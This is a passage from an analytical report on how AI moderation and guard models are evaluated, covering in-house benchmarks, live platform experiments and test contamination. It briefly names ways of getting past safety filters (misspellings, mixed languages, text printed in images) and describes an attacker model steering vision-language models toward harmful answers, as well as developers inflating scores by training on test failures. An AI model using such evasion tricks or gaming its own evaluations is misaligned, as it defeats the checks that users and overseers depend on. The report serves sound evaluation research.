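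The developer's interest in the result is a problem even when everyone is honest. The same company chooses the cases, writes the policy, trains the model and decides which results go into the headline average. One in-house test can decide a ranking. On nine text tests of harmful requests, one of them internal, SingGuard-8B averages 0.8740, ahead of the next-best open model, YuFeng-XGuard, at 0.8666. Without the internal test, the averages would be 0.8715 and 0.8705, practically a tie. The internal test may be good, but readers who don't trust it have little reason to prefer SingGuard on this measure.

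A platform should trust its own carefully built test more than any public one. The company knows its policy and can inspect every error. It also has a strong incentive to make the test honest, because a bad choice would bring complaints, fines and extra work for reviewers. A public average is a poor substitute, since a model can do well on memes and weapons and still miss the codes that lead users to another app.

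Public tests are more useful than in-house ones to almost everyone outside the company selling the model, including other companies, researchers and regulators. They need to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, which they can't do with results that only the seller can produce. Even a flawed public test is useful because people can find the flaws, correct the labels and rerun the models. For an outside buyer, an in-house score is mainly a reason to request a trial on the buyer's own data.

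### Hidden tests, partial release and audits

A third party can keep a test secret without leaving the developer in charge of it. It collects the items, sets the rules, runs each model and publishes the scores. Developers can't choose favourable items or leave out a bad result, and every model is given the same test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way. MLCommons publishes some practice prompts but hides those used for official results. The benchmark began with text, and an early version of a related jailbreak test, released in October 2025, added prompts that combine text and images.

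AILuminate tests how chat models respond to hazardous prompts, not whether they can apply a marketplace's rules to a listing. The SingGuard Team used AILuminate1K to test guard models on text requests, but they ran the test themselves. The prompts were not hidden from the developer, so the result lacks the protection of an official one.

Hidden tests for moderation would be harder to run. Platforms disagree about what to remove, so the organiser would have to write a common policy or put a different policy in each prompt, as Piao and colleagues did. It would also need permission to hold harmful images. If it couldn't lawfully send some of them to a commercial service, the developer would have to provide a copy of the model to run on the organiser's computers. Outsiders still couldn't inspect the labels, so they would have to trust the organiser instead of the developer. That is an improvement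 if the organiser has no stake in the results, but an industry consortium may depend on fees from the companies it tests.

Partial release is easier to arrange. A company could publish a random sample of the items it can lawfully share, with faces and account names removed. Outsiders could then check the labels and run other models on the sample. If they found 10 wrong labels in 200 randomly chosen items, they could estimate the error rate at about 5%, give or take 3 points. The sample would have to be random, because a company that chose its clearest cases would make the test look better than it is. The estimate wouldn't apply to categories the company had to leave out, which may be the most serious ones.

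An outside audit could cover even those categories, because the images wouldn't have to leave the company. An auditor with legal permission could relabel a sample without seeing the original answers, rerun the models and search the training data for copies of test items. The auditor could then publish the error and false-positive rates without the images. Neither Alibaba's team nor Zhang and colleagues report such an audit. The main risk is that the company pays the auditor and controls what the auditor can see, so the audit report should state who chose the samples and which data were off limits.

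## Measurements from live moderation systems

Platforms need to know what changes when a model starts acting on real posts, which tests on stored items can't show directly. *Yuvion VL* contains no live results, and Zhang and colleagues describe Xuanwu's business results as offline evaluations. Other companies, mostly short-video platforms, have published some live results. These rarely use the same measures as offline tests, partly because violations are much rarer in real traffic than in most test sets.

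### Rare violations

The earlier example with 100 violations in 10,000 posts showed how rare violations reduce precision. In general, if a share *p* of posts is unsafe, and a model has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows how a hypothetical model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would perform on a balanced test, on 10,000 posts of which 1% are unsafe, and on 250 of those posts that a lightweight screening model has picked out. In this example, the screening model keeps 80 of the 100 unsafe posts.

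| | Balanced test | All posts | Screened posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts judged | 1,000 | 10,000 | 250 |
| Unsafe posts among them | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| Unsafe posts caught | 450 | 90 | 72 |
| Safe posts flagged | 25 | 495 | about 9 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% | 89% |
| Share of all unsafe posts caught | 90% | 90% | 72% |

The same model's precision falls from 95% to 15%. Screening raises it to 89%, but 20 unsafe posts never reach the main model. A test using only posts that reach the main model would still show 90% recall, although the whole system catches 72% of unsafe posts.

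In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) show the effect with real posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. They collected 1,000 random posts, 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own system had labelled as harmful, and 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones. Two of the researchers judged the text and images of each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.5, which did best on the random posts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

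| Posts | Unsafe, according to the researchers | Precision | Recall | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 55% | 67% | 1–2% |
| Similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 80% | 87% | about 12% |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 88% | 97% | about two thirds |

Gemini was least precise on the random posts, even though it flagged a far smaller share of the safe ones there. Bluesky's system had already wrongly flagged the safe posts in the bottom row, so they were unusually hard to classify, while most random posts are plainly harmless. A test with difficult safe items therefore overstates the false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, while a test with easy ones understates it. For example, none of the four models in the main comparison flagged any of 1,000 further posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities.

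The random sample contains only about 27 unsafe posts, so Gemini's recall of 67% could be off by 18 points in either direction. All four models had lower precision on the random posts (31–55%) than on the labelled ones (87–88%), so that gap is more reliable.

Llama Guard, a guard model trained for safety, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap.

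### Online experiments

In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly divides users or content between an old system and a new one and compares the results. Because the split is random, a news event or a holiday affects both groups equally. Running the models on stored Bluesky posts was not an A/B test, since nobody acted on the models' outputs.

*VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an A/B test of KuaiMod, a seven-billion-parameter moderation model from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. In the offline test, 42% of the 1,000 videos broke the rules. KuaiMod caught 84.6% of those and flagged 1.9% of the others, for a precision of 97%. If only 1% of videos broke the rules, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. That figure may be too high, because the harmless test videos came from a queue of high-quality videos that no user had reported.

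Kuaishou's online test avoided this problem by giving KuaiMod only videos that users had reported more than five times. The platform stopped promoting the ones KuaiMod classified as violations. The rate of user reports fell by 24.34% in Kuaishou's lightweight app and by 18.98% in its Featured section, each of which has over 10 million daily users. The number of daily users and the time they spent changed by less than 0.02%. Kuaishou ran the test and measured the results itself. Lu and colleagues don't specify how long it lasted, whether they randomised users or videos, or how large the margin of error was.

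The drop of about a fifth in user reports is probably a real benefit, but the report rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Hiding every reported video, including the harmless ones, would lower the rate at least as much. The stable user numbers suggest that KuaiMod didn't remove many popular videos by mistake, but wrongly removing obscure ones would barely affect those numbers. KuaiMod also relies partly on user comments, which a new video doesn't have yet. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using KuaiMod as a second check on reported videos, but not as a filter at upload.

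TikTok uses a screening stage like the one in the example above. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and discards 97.5% of traffic. A VLM judges the rest. In A/B tests on 12 types of violation, the new system took 41.27% more automatic moderation actions on average, with a range of 22% to 66%. Precision improved by 19.16%. The TikTok team don't report how long the tests ran or what unit they randomised.

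More actions could mean more mistakes, so the gain in precision is important. But the team does not report the starting precision or make clear whether the 19.16% gain is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, correct actions rose by roughly 68%, but wrong ones fell only if the old system's precision was above about 60%. Below that, the new system would have removed more harmless videos despite being more precise.

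In the offline test, the best F1 rose from 36.8 for an older type of classifier to 61.3 for the VLM. The live results can't confirm this gain because F1 requires recall, which the team didn't report for the live system. They also took the 50,000 offline test videos from the router's output, so neither the offline nor the live results count violations among the videos the router discarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router could cause the system to miss violations.

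A newer system from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has more impressive figures, but they come from a simulation, which is a weaker design. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLM that describes each video in words, with attention to possible violations, for other parts of the moderation system to use. The paper reports that view-weighted leakage, which measures the violations the system misses, fell from 0.255% to 0.146%, and "overkill" fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. It doesn't define overkill, but the term presumably means the share of removals that were wrong, since a platform is unlikely to remove a third of its harmless videos.

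Yang and colleagues give one result from after the launch. When the platform added UNIVID to its first filter, precision rose from 35.9% to 75.6% and "violation hit volume" rose by 11.5%. The comparison is between two periods, with no control group, so a change in policy or in the mix of videos could account for part of the change. The result also depends on what "hit" means. If it means a correctly flagged violation, the system found 11.5% more violations, but if it means any flag, the system found more than twice as many violations as before.

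The most clearly described of these company experiments deals with copied videos rather than harmful ones. In *MatchLM2Lite* (2026), a short-video platform randomly assigned users to an old or new detector for two weeks, using 10% of its video traffic. The new detector reduced the rate of views of copied videos by 2.5%, with no significant change in the time users spent on the platform. The effect is small, but the metric measures what people saw, which a count of moderation actions does not.

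### An experiment with outside analysts

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyses two larger trials at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. It covers 100,000 users in each trial, half with a filter for offensive text and half without. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data. The academic researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish, and the company reviewed the paper only for factual accuracy and confidential information.

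The 2022 trial hid comments that a user had reported and that a Nextdoor model then scored as likely to break the rules. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, probably because most people had already seen a comment by the time someone reported it. KuaiMod also relies on user reports, so it has the same drawback.

The trial that began in 2023 scored posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them. The filter used Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. However, the researchers also used Perspective to decide which posts counted as offensive, a method that would make any moderation model look good. The 95% shows that the filter hid what it was supposed to hide, but not that it caught 95% of the posts that people would find offensive.

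Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or how many offensive posts they wrote. In the later trial, the share of the posts they saw that users reported didn't fall either, unlike at Kuaishou. The difference may come from how each company chose what to hide. Kuaishou started with videos that users had reported, so hiding them was bound to reduce reports, while Nextdoor chose posts by their toxicity score. Reports at Nextdoor were also very rare, averaging less than one per 100 users, so the trial could easily have missed a real fall.

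### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Most platforms don't publish experiments, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to disclose some information about errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes the rules. Platforms must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and some must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. A 2024 regulation introduced standard templates, in which platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". They must also explain how they calculated these figures.

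Recall figures from a live moderation system need an explanation of how the platform estimated the number of violations that stayed up. Reviewers can measure precision by checking removed posts, but recall also requires that estimate. One platform might get it from a random sample of all posts and another from user reports. The platform that relied on user reports would probably find fewer misses and so calculate a higher recall.

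Accuracy is even less useful, because most posts are harmless. On the random posts that Majumdar and colleagues checked, Bluesky's own system was about 97.6% accurate but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. A system that never flagged anything would have been 97.3% accurate.

In practice, the reports are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds that many platforms using the standard templates left out the required figures by language. X gave them for only seven languages, although the EU has 24 official ones. YouTube split its figures between one file for users' content and another for advertisements. Without figures by language, a good overall score could hide poor moderation in a smaller language.

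Even complete reports would be a weak basis for choosing a model, because a platform's error rate also depends on its policy, thresholds, users and human moderators. The figures are more useful for tracking one platform over time, provided that it doesn't change its method.

### Harm that nobody reported

Like moderation logs, user reports and appeals miss harmful posts that nobody noticed or bothered to report. Some of the worst material may go unreported because everyone who sees it wants it there, as in a group that trades illegal goods. A live system can therefore have falling report rates and high precision while missing most violations.

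Bluesky's results suggest that a live moderation system can leave many unsafe posts unlabelled. The researchers judged more than a third of the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones to be unsafe. They picked these posts as the most likely to be harmful, so the rate doesn't apply to all unlabelled posts. The published figures for the random posts disagree slightly. A labelling rate of 0.6% means that Bluesky labelled six posts, but a recall of 12% with no false alarms implies about three. On either count, Bluesky's system missed more than three quarters of the unsafe posts. Some of these may be differences of interpretation, since Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow.

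The best remedy is to have people review a random sample of everything on the platform, including posts that no system flagged. When violations are rare, this takes a lot of reviewing. Estimating recall to within 5 points can take almost 400 unsafe posts. To find that many, reviewers would have to read about 14,000 posts at Bluesky's rate of 2.7%, or almost 40,000 at a rate of 1%. They would have to read far more for a separate estimate of one rare category, such as threats. Reviewing posts that resemble known violations finds misses with less work, but it doesn't show how common misses are overall.

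Measurements from even a large random sample depend on what reviewers recognise. If they don't know that a string of letters on a poster is an account code, they will mark the poster as safe, and the model's failure to flag it will count as a correct decision. ByteDance's system examines only some frames of each video, so it can miss a violation that appears in a single frame, and reviewers who skim the video could miss it too.

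Short experiments also can't show how violators will respond. During a two-week test on a tenth of traffic, the old system still checks most of their posts, so they have little reason to change their methods. Once the new system covers the whole platform, they can look for disguises that get past it, and its recall may fall even though the model hasn't changed.

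## Contamination: when test material reaches training

Few developers publish live results, so most claims about safety models rest on stored tests. A stored test loses much of its value if the model has already learned from its items or very similar ones, a problem called contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a translation and grammar benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages.

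### Four routes into training

| Route | What helps the model | A leak in the strict sense? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scale pretraining | Copies of the test posted online | Yes | Withhold the test, or remove copies from the training data |
| Training on the rest of the dataset | Other items with the same origin and labelling habits | No | Add a test from another source |
| Near-duplicates across the split | An almost identical item, or another item about the same thing | In effect, yes | Keep related items on the same side |
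| Repeated tuning on test failures | The developer's knowledge of what the model got wrong | Not necessarily | Keep a second test sealed |

Pretraining data come largely from the web, where copies of public tests can circulate for years. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which introduces a regularly updated multimodal test, cites Meta's finding that over 16% of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam benchmark, had leaked into LLaMA 2's training data. A leaked copy raises a model's score most if it includes the answer. Training on a web page that shows a meme, for example, exposes the model to the picture but not to whether Facebook's annotators labelled it hateful.

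*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which even masked or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as clean examples from the same domain. Both works also cite evidence that larger models gain more from contamination. Pretraining leaks could therefore help GPT-5.4 at least as much as a small specialised model.

Training on the rest of the dataset a test is drawn from is ordinary practice, but it makes the test in-distribution. The model's score can then rise more than its ability to judge harmful content from other sources.

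Near-duplicates are easy to overlook because the items aren't identical. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) traced patient codes through public collections of tissue images and found that 92.3% to 100% of cases overlapped between training and test data. A model could score well by recognising the patient or the hospital instead of reading the tissue, and accuracy was higher on the overlapping slides. The equivalent in moderation would be a seller who posts the same banned product in ten slightly different listings, some of which end up in the training data and others in the test data.

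Repeated tuning can raise a score even when no test items are copied into training. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a 500-item test. Each version would get 80% of new items right. If the versions made independent errors, the best version would score about 83% on the test by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. But a team that also studies the errors and trains on similar cases could gain far more.

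### What Yuvion VL learned from the public sets

The appendix to *Yuvion VL* discloses training on the public safety datasets. The last column gives the range of score changes for the four Yuvion models, each compared with its base model.

| Dataset | Training portion | Test portion | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOD | about 9,400 images | about 1,200 images | +42.7 to +61.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | about 4,000 items | about 329 questions | +25.3 to +53.5 |
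| MMHS150K | 10,000 tweets | 1,000 tweets | +11.0 to +15.3 |
| ProGuard | 90% of items | 10% of items | −17.2 to +15.0 |
| EVADE-Bench | official training images | official test images | +3.2 to +13.7 |
| LlavaGuard | not specified | official test split | +8.0 to +15.3 |
| Hateful Memes | not specified | later test split | −0.4 to +8.3 |
| UnsafeBench | not specified | official test split | +1.8 to +8.1 |

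To prevent direct leakage, the team kept all three images for each MM-SafetyBench question on the same side of the train-test split, so the model never trained on a test question with a different picture. The counts are consistent with this, since setting aside 329 of the 1,680 questions leaves 1,351, which at three images each makes 4,053 image-text pairs. But the training and test questions still share the benchmark's stock phrases. For MMHS150K, the team removed the test tweets before drawing the training sample.

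The HOD and ProGuard papers describe only sampling, with no such grouping. If a ProGuard test item has one near-duplicate in the dataset, a random 90/10 split puts it in the training portion about 90% of the time. With two, at least one ends up there 99% of the time. The odds for HOD are similar. The datasets may not contain many near-duplicates, but searching for them would take little effort.

On average, the Yuvion models gained 16 to 27 points on the five datasets whose training portions the team says it used, and 4 to 10 points on the other three. Much of the difference comes from HOD and MM-SafetyBench, whose tests contain no safe items. Without those two, the reasoning models still gained about 13 and 14 points on the sets they trained on, compared with about 5 and 4 on the others. The instruct models don't show this pattern, partly because the 32B version did badly on ProGuard. The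 team may also have trained on the official training portions of the other three datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training on a dataset doesn't guarantee a high score on it. After training on EVADE-Bench's images, the four models scored only 50 to 59 on its test. Disguised product listings seem harder to learn from examples than photos of guns and cigarettes.

### Testing on unfamiliar sources

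*Yuvion VL* includes one experiment in which the training data and tests came from different sources. The team applied reinforcement learning to a Yuvion reasoning model using public guard-model data.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard | 77.9 | 82.1 | +4.2 |
| MMSafetyAware | 48.7 | 59.5 | +10.8 |
| MLLMGuard | 48.2 | 67.1 | +18.9 |
| In-house safety average | 72.8 | 72.6 | −0.2 |

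The gains on the three public tests are the paper's best evidence that safety training carries over to unfamiliar sources. The text understates these gains as 4% to 10%, while the table shows a gain of almost 19 points on MLLMGuard. The stated range doesn't match the relative gains either, which would be 5%, 22% and 39%. The in-house average hardly moved, so improvement on public guard tests is a poor predictor of improvement on Alibaba's own tasks.

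The ProGuard result also helps in judging the main results, where the two reasoning models score 95.1 and 95.4 after training on 90% of that dataset, compared with 80.1 and 80.6 for their base models. The model in the experiment, which presumably hadn't trained on ProGuard, scored 77.9. Guard data from other sources then raised its score to about 2 points above those of the base models. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the 15-point gain on ProGuard in the main results came from training on ProGuard itself.

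The size of that effect is uncertain because the team don't give the size of the model in the experiment, and the prompt, test items or metric may also have differed. The in-house average of 72.8 is well below the 80.5 and 82.6 that the two reasoning models reach in the main table, so the model or the tests differed in some way. The team could measure the effect by training one model with ProGuard's data and one without, then running both on the same test items.

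### Failures mined from evaluation results

The team keep adding disguised content to the training data in a cycle they call a data flywheel. They collect cases the model gets wrong, "systematically mined from evaluation results and production deployments", and use an image generator to make similar cases for training.

This is a sensible way to improve a moderation model, and using mistakes from production poses little problem for measurement if the tests contain different cases. Using mistakes from evaluations is riskier. If those evaluations include the in-house sets whose scores the team publishes, altered copies of failed test items went into the training data. *Yuvion VL* doesn't specify which evaluations supplied the failures. The team may have used separate development sets, which would leave the published scores unaffected.

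Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 in-house items right. The team then trains it on variants of the 200 items it got wrong, after which it gets 120 of those 200 right and scores 92%. On 1,000 new items from the same source, the training might correct only 40 of the 200 mistakes the model would have made before, for a score of 84%. The model would have improved on both sets, but the published gain of 12 points would be three times the 4-point gain on new items.

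The in-house tier could also contain near-duplicates of training examples, even if the team never mined its failures. Alibaba's moderation work supplied both the in-house tests and much of the safety training data, and the same advert or product photo can appear in many cases. The team don't describe splitting these cases by seller, image or date. The simplest remedy is to train on cases from before a certain day and test on later ones, which also resembles the model's actual task of judging new posts. Another option is to set aside part of each in-house set and never look at the errors on it. If the score on the rest rose much faster than the score on this part, the team would know the model was learning the test.

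### A held-out test from one's own corpus

In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built both the training and the test data for a seven-billion-parameter guard model that checks conversations with several turns and images. They started with 348 harmful goals. For each goal, an attacker model tried several ways of leading another VLM towards a harmful answer, and the team kept 756 unsafe conversations. They added 2,000 ordinary conversations from an existing dataset and 1,728 altered versions. They used 4,045 of the resulting 4,484 conversations for training, 109 for validation and 330 for testing.

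The team drew the test set before running any experiments and kept it separate from the training set. This prevents exact copies and stops the developer from choosing a favourable sample later, but it doesn't necessarily prevent near-duplicates. There are more than two unsafe conversations per goal, so a test conversation could share its goal, and perhaps its images, with a training conversation. Splitting by goal, as Alibaba's team split MM-SafetyBench by question, would prevent this.

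The corpus's unsafe conversations came from the attacker model and its ordinary ones from another dataset, so a guard could also do well by recognising the attacker's style. The test set has the same two sources, so it can't show whether a guard is doing this. VLGuard, the outside test Huang and colleagues used, is more informative. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

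| Measure | LLaVAShield | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own test, F1 on the user's messages | 95.7 | 75.5 |
| Own test, precision on the user's messages | 100% | 100% |
| VLGuard, F1 | 90.5 | 86.4 |
| VLGuard, recall | 98.7% | 76.8% |
| VLGuard, precision | 83.6% | 98.7% |
| VLGuard, safe items flagged | about 35% | about 2% |

LLaVAShield's lead in F1 shrank from 20 points on its own in-distribution test to 4 on VLGuard. The guard never flagged a harmless user on its own test, but it flagged about a third of the safe items on VLGuard. A platform that relied on the first test would have expected almost no false alarms. The drop isn't all due to memorisation, because VLGuard also differs in format and in its definition of harm. But buyers should expect this kind of drop when a guard is used on new material.

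Huang and colleagues also checked whether LLaVAShield follows policy changes. They took 50 unsafe test conversations that both LLaVAShield and GPT-5-mini had flagged and removed the violated rules from the prompt, which made "safe" the correct answer. LLaVAShield then flagged none of them, while GPT-5-mini still flagged 30% of the users and 34% of the assistants. This counts against the idea that LLaVAShield only recognises the attacker's style. However, its training data included conversations that the team had relabelled as safe after changing the policy in the prompt, so this test too resembled its training data.

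### Matching test items against training data

Developers with access to the training data can search it for test items. For text, a program splits each test item into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and looks for the same runs in the training data. It can also turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the training items with the closest embeddings, which can catch paraphrases. The developer then removes the matching items from the test and compares the model's scores on the full and cleaned versions.

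*IronLLM* (2026) compares a small language model's scores on full benchmarks with its scores after possibly contaminated items were removed. On most benchmarks, the two scores differed by no more than 2.5 points, and some scores rose slightly after the removal. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the removed items may have been easier or harder than the rest.

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Alibaba's team used these hashes, along with a similar method for text, to remove duplicates from their general reasoning data, but they don't describe using them to compare the safety training data with the tests. Hashes would catch reposted photos but could miss pictures that an image generator has reworked, so finding variants made by the flywheel would also require embeddings.

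### Probing the model directly

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a method that hides a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it has no good way to work out the exact wording of a wrong one. Commercial language models often reproduced that wording, which strongly suggests that they had seen the questions.

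Other methods look for statistical traces of contamination and can give misleading results. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, also tested the detectors themselves. One detector checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled order, as it might after training on the original file. The detector flagged PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, but it gave the same signal for a baseline model with no medical specialisation. They therefore attributed the result to the order of PathVQA's items. They advise against relying on two other common signals without a similar baseline.

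**Removing the image** is a simple way to check a VLM for contamination. MMStar (2024) is a benchmark of questions from earlier multimodal benchmarks, excluding those that had leaked or didn't require the image. Its designers also proposed a test for leakage, which *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes. The tester runs the model on questions that require an image, with the images removed, before and after training. If the score rises, the model has probably memorised some of the items.

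A version of this test would suit MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful phrase appears in the image and not in the question text. If the Yuvion models still answered "unsafe" when the image was blank, they would be reacting to the wording of the question. The prompt and the questions are public, so anyone with access to the models could run the test in an afternoon.

**Altering the image** is the method that Park and colleagues propose. They start with a multiple-choice question about an image, such as the speed limit on a road sign, and proceed in five steps:

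1. They pick one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of the image that fits the new answer.
3. An image generator uses the description and the outlines of the original to make a new image with the same layout but, for example, a different number on the sign.
4. People discard images that don't clearly support the new answer.
5. The tester compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered versions. A model that understands the image should do about as well on both, while one that memorised the old answer will do worse on the altered version.

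To test whether this works, they deliberately trained two open VLMs on the test items. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar. An epoch is one full pass through the test items, and LoRA is a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | Altered images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | 19.4 |
| LoRA, 1 epoch | 52.5 | 44.2 | 26.7 |
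| LoRA, 3 epochs | 54.3 | 38.2 | 30.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 41.8 | 33.3 | 19.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 50.7 | 37.0 | 8.7 |

Every contaminated version did worse on the altered images, and the clean one did much better. The other model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 99.0 on the original questions after three epochs of standard fine-tuning but only 56.0 on the altered ones. Removing the images was a less reliable test. It barely detected contamination after one epoch of standard fine-tuning and missed it after three, because the text-only score fell.

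The clean LLaVA model's 31-point gain shows that the altered images were much easier than the originals. A model that had memorised only a tenth of the test could therefore still improve on them and pass as clean. Park and colleagues trained on the whole test, so their results show that the method catches heavy contamination. Filtering also left only 478 of MMStar's 1,500 questions.

For safety tests, the alteration should change whether the item is harmful. Piao and colleagues did this when they turned a weapon into a camera. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) does it on a larger scale, with 1,181 image-text scenarios drawn from public safety data and 2,452 variants. Most of the important variants remove whatever made the original unsafe, for example by replacing a threatening phrase in the image. Eleven VLMs responded correctly to both the unsafe original and its safe variant in 30% to 58% of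 pairs.

These low scores don't prove contamination, since a model can also fail because it misread the picture or is too cautious. A developer could learn more from the variants by testing a model before and after training it on the public source data. If the model improved on the originals but not on the variants, it probably learned the items or their style.

### New prompts for guard models

Writing new test items is the most direct check, but a lower score on them can have several causes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten text guard models from seven organisations, including versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. New prompts can also be harder, or disguise harmful requests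 in ways the guards weren't trained to detect.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even more extreme case. A public classifier for prompt attacks had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, which is plausible for the perfect score. The zero is harder to interpret because the second benchmark tests the detection of harmful content, and a classifier built to spot attempts to override a model's instructions may not treat a plain request for something dangerous as an attack. To separate memorisation from a change of task, the second test should match the first in format, policy and difficulty.

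A good score on new tests doesn't rule out contamination either. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English language models, reports deliberately mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training. The contaminated models did at least as well as the uncontaminated versions on tasks with little or no leakage. Park and colleagues' models, in contrast, got worse on altered items, perhaps because they were trained only on the test. Contamination in a large and varied training mixture could therefore raise some scores without lowering scores on new tests. Only a gap between scores on old and new tests of equal difficulty would reveal it.

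### Benchmarks that renew themselves

Regularly renewing test items limits how long a leaked item can affect scores. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates new versions of existing safety tests. It rewrites the text with synonyms, misspellings or a mixture of languages. It changes the image by flipping it, inverting its colours, adding objects or generating a new picture from a description. It also moves content between text and image, for example by printing the request in the image. Another model checks that the altered item keeps the original meaning.

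The table shows some results on MLLMGuard, a safety test for chat models in English and Chinese. Each figure is the share of answers with a perfect safety rating.

| Model | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.4% | 51.9% | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 24.7% | −15.7 |
| InternVL3-78B | 39.0% | 21.4% | −17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.8% | 14.7% | −4.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method mitigates data contamination. The new versions are less likely to match a model's training data, but the lower scores do not show that the models had memorised the originals. Misspellings, mixed languages and printed text are known ways of getting past safeguards, so they also make the test harder for a clean model, meaning one not trained on the test material. LLaVA-1.5 lost 4 points even though it dates from 2023, a year before MLLMGuard. Park and colleagues avoided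 this problem by checking that clean models did better on their altered items.

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, go further and build entire tests without human labour. Their system, VLSafetyBencher, filters a pool of about 300,000 images, writes questions whose harm depends on the image, rewords or alters the results, and then selects 4,000 items. The process took 7.57 days and cost $1.34 in API fees. That figure excludes the use of 16 high-end graphics processors, which would total about 2,900 processor-hours if they ran the whole time.

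About 134,000 of the pool's images come from existing datasets, so some models may have been trained on them. The questions are new, which makes memorised answers less useful, but a model could still recognise an image as one that appears in safety tests. The 106,000 images from social media may be less likely to have appeared in training data.

How the system selects items also affects what the test can show. Half of an item's selection score depends on how much the models disagree about it, which the system measures as

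−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of models that give a harmful answer. The value is 1 if half the models do so and 0 if all or none do. Harmfulness has a weight of 0.3 and diversity 0.2. Leaving diversity aside, an item that trips half the models scores about 0.65, while one that trips all of them scores about 0.30. The resulting test is good at ranking models, and the gap between the safest and least safe is 70 points, compared with 54 for SafeBench. But it tends to leave out weaknesses that every model shares, which are arguably the most important ones to find.

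Three guard models judged whether responses were harmful, and no person checked the harm labels on the finished test, so the models' errors remain in the test. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 150 items by hand, but only to check whether the text and image interacted as intended. Of these, 140 did.

Scores from different editions of a renewed test aren't directly comparable. When Zhu and colleagues replaced half of SafeBench with new items, the average attack success rate rose from 22.8% to 31.8%, which would look like a decline in safety. The organiser can correct for this by running some of the same models on both editions. It can also carry over a small set of items that it keeps secret, just as *M-GATE* keeps its test private and publishes only examples. Those items would eventually leak too if developers could submit new model versions often enough and tune on the results.

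## Comparing a specialised model with larger commercial models

The headline claim in *Yuvion VL* is that Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model scores an average of 6.7 points higher on safety-related tasks than leading closed commercial models like GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus. The team also claim a 9.9-point lead over open models of similar size. They don't explain how they calculated either figure, but readers can reconstruct both from the published scores.

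### Where the 6.7 points come from

On the 12 sets of the safety tier, the 32B instruct model averages 76.9, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the large models on this tier, averages 71.4. On the 21 business-tier sets included in the team's average, they score 82.8 and 74.9. The 32B model therefore leads by 5.5 points on the safety tier and 7.9 on the business tier, a mean of 6.7.

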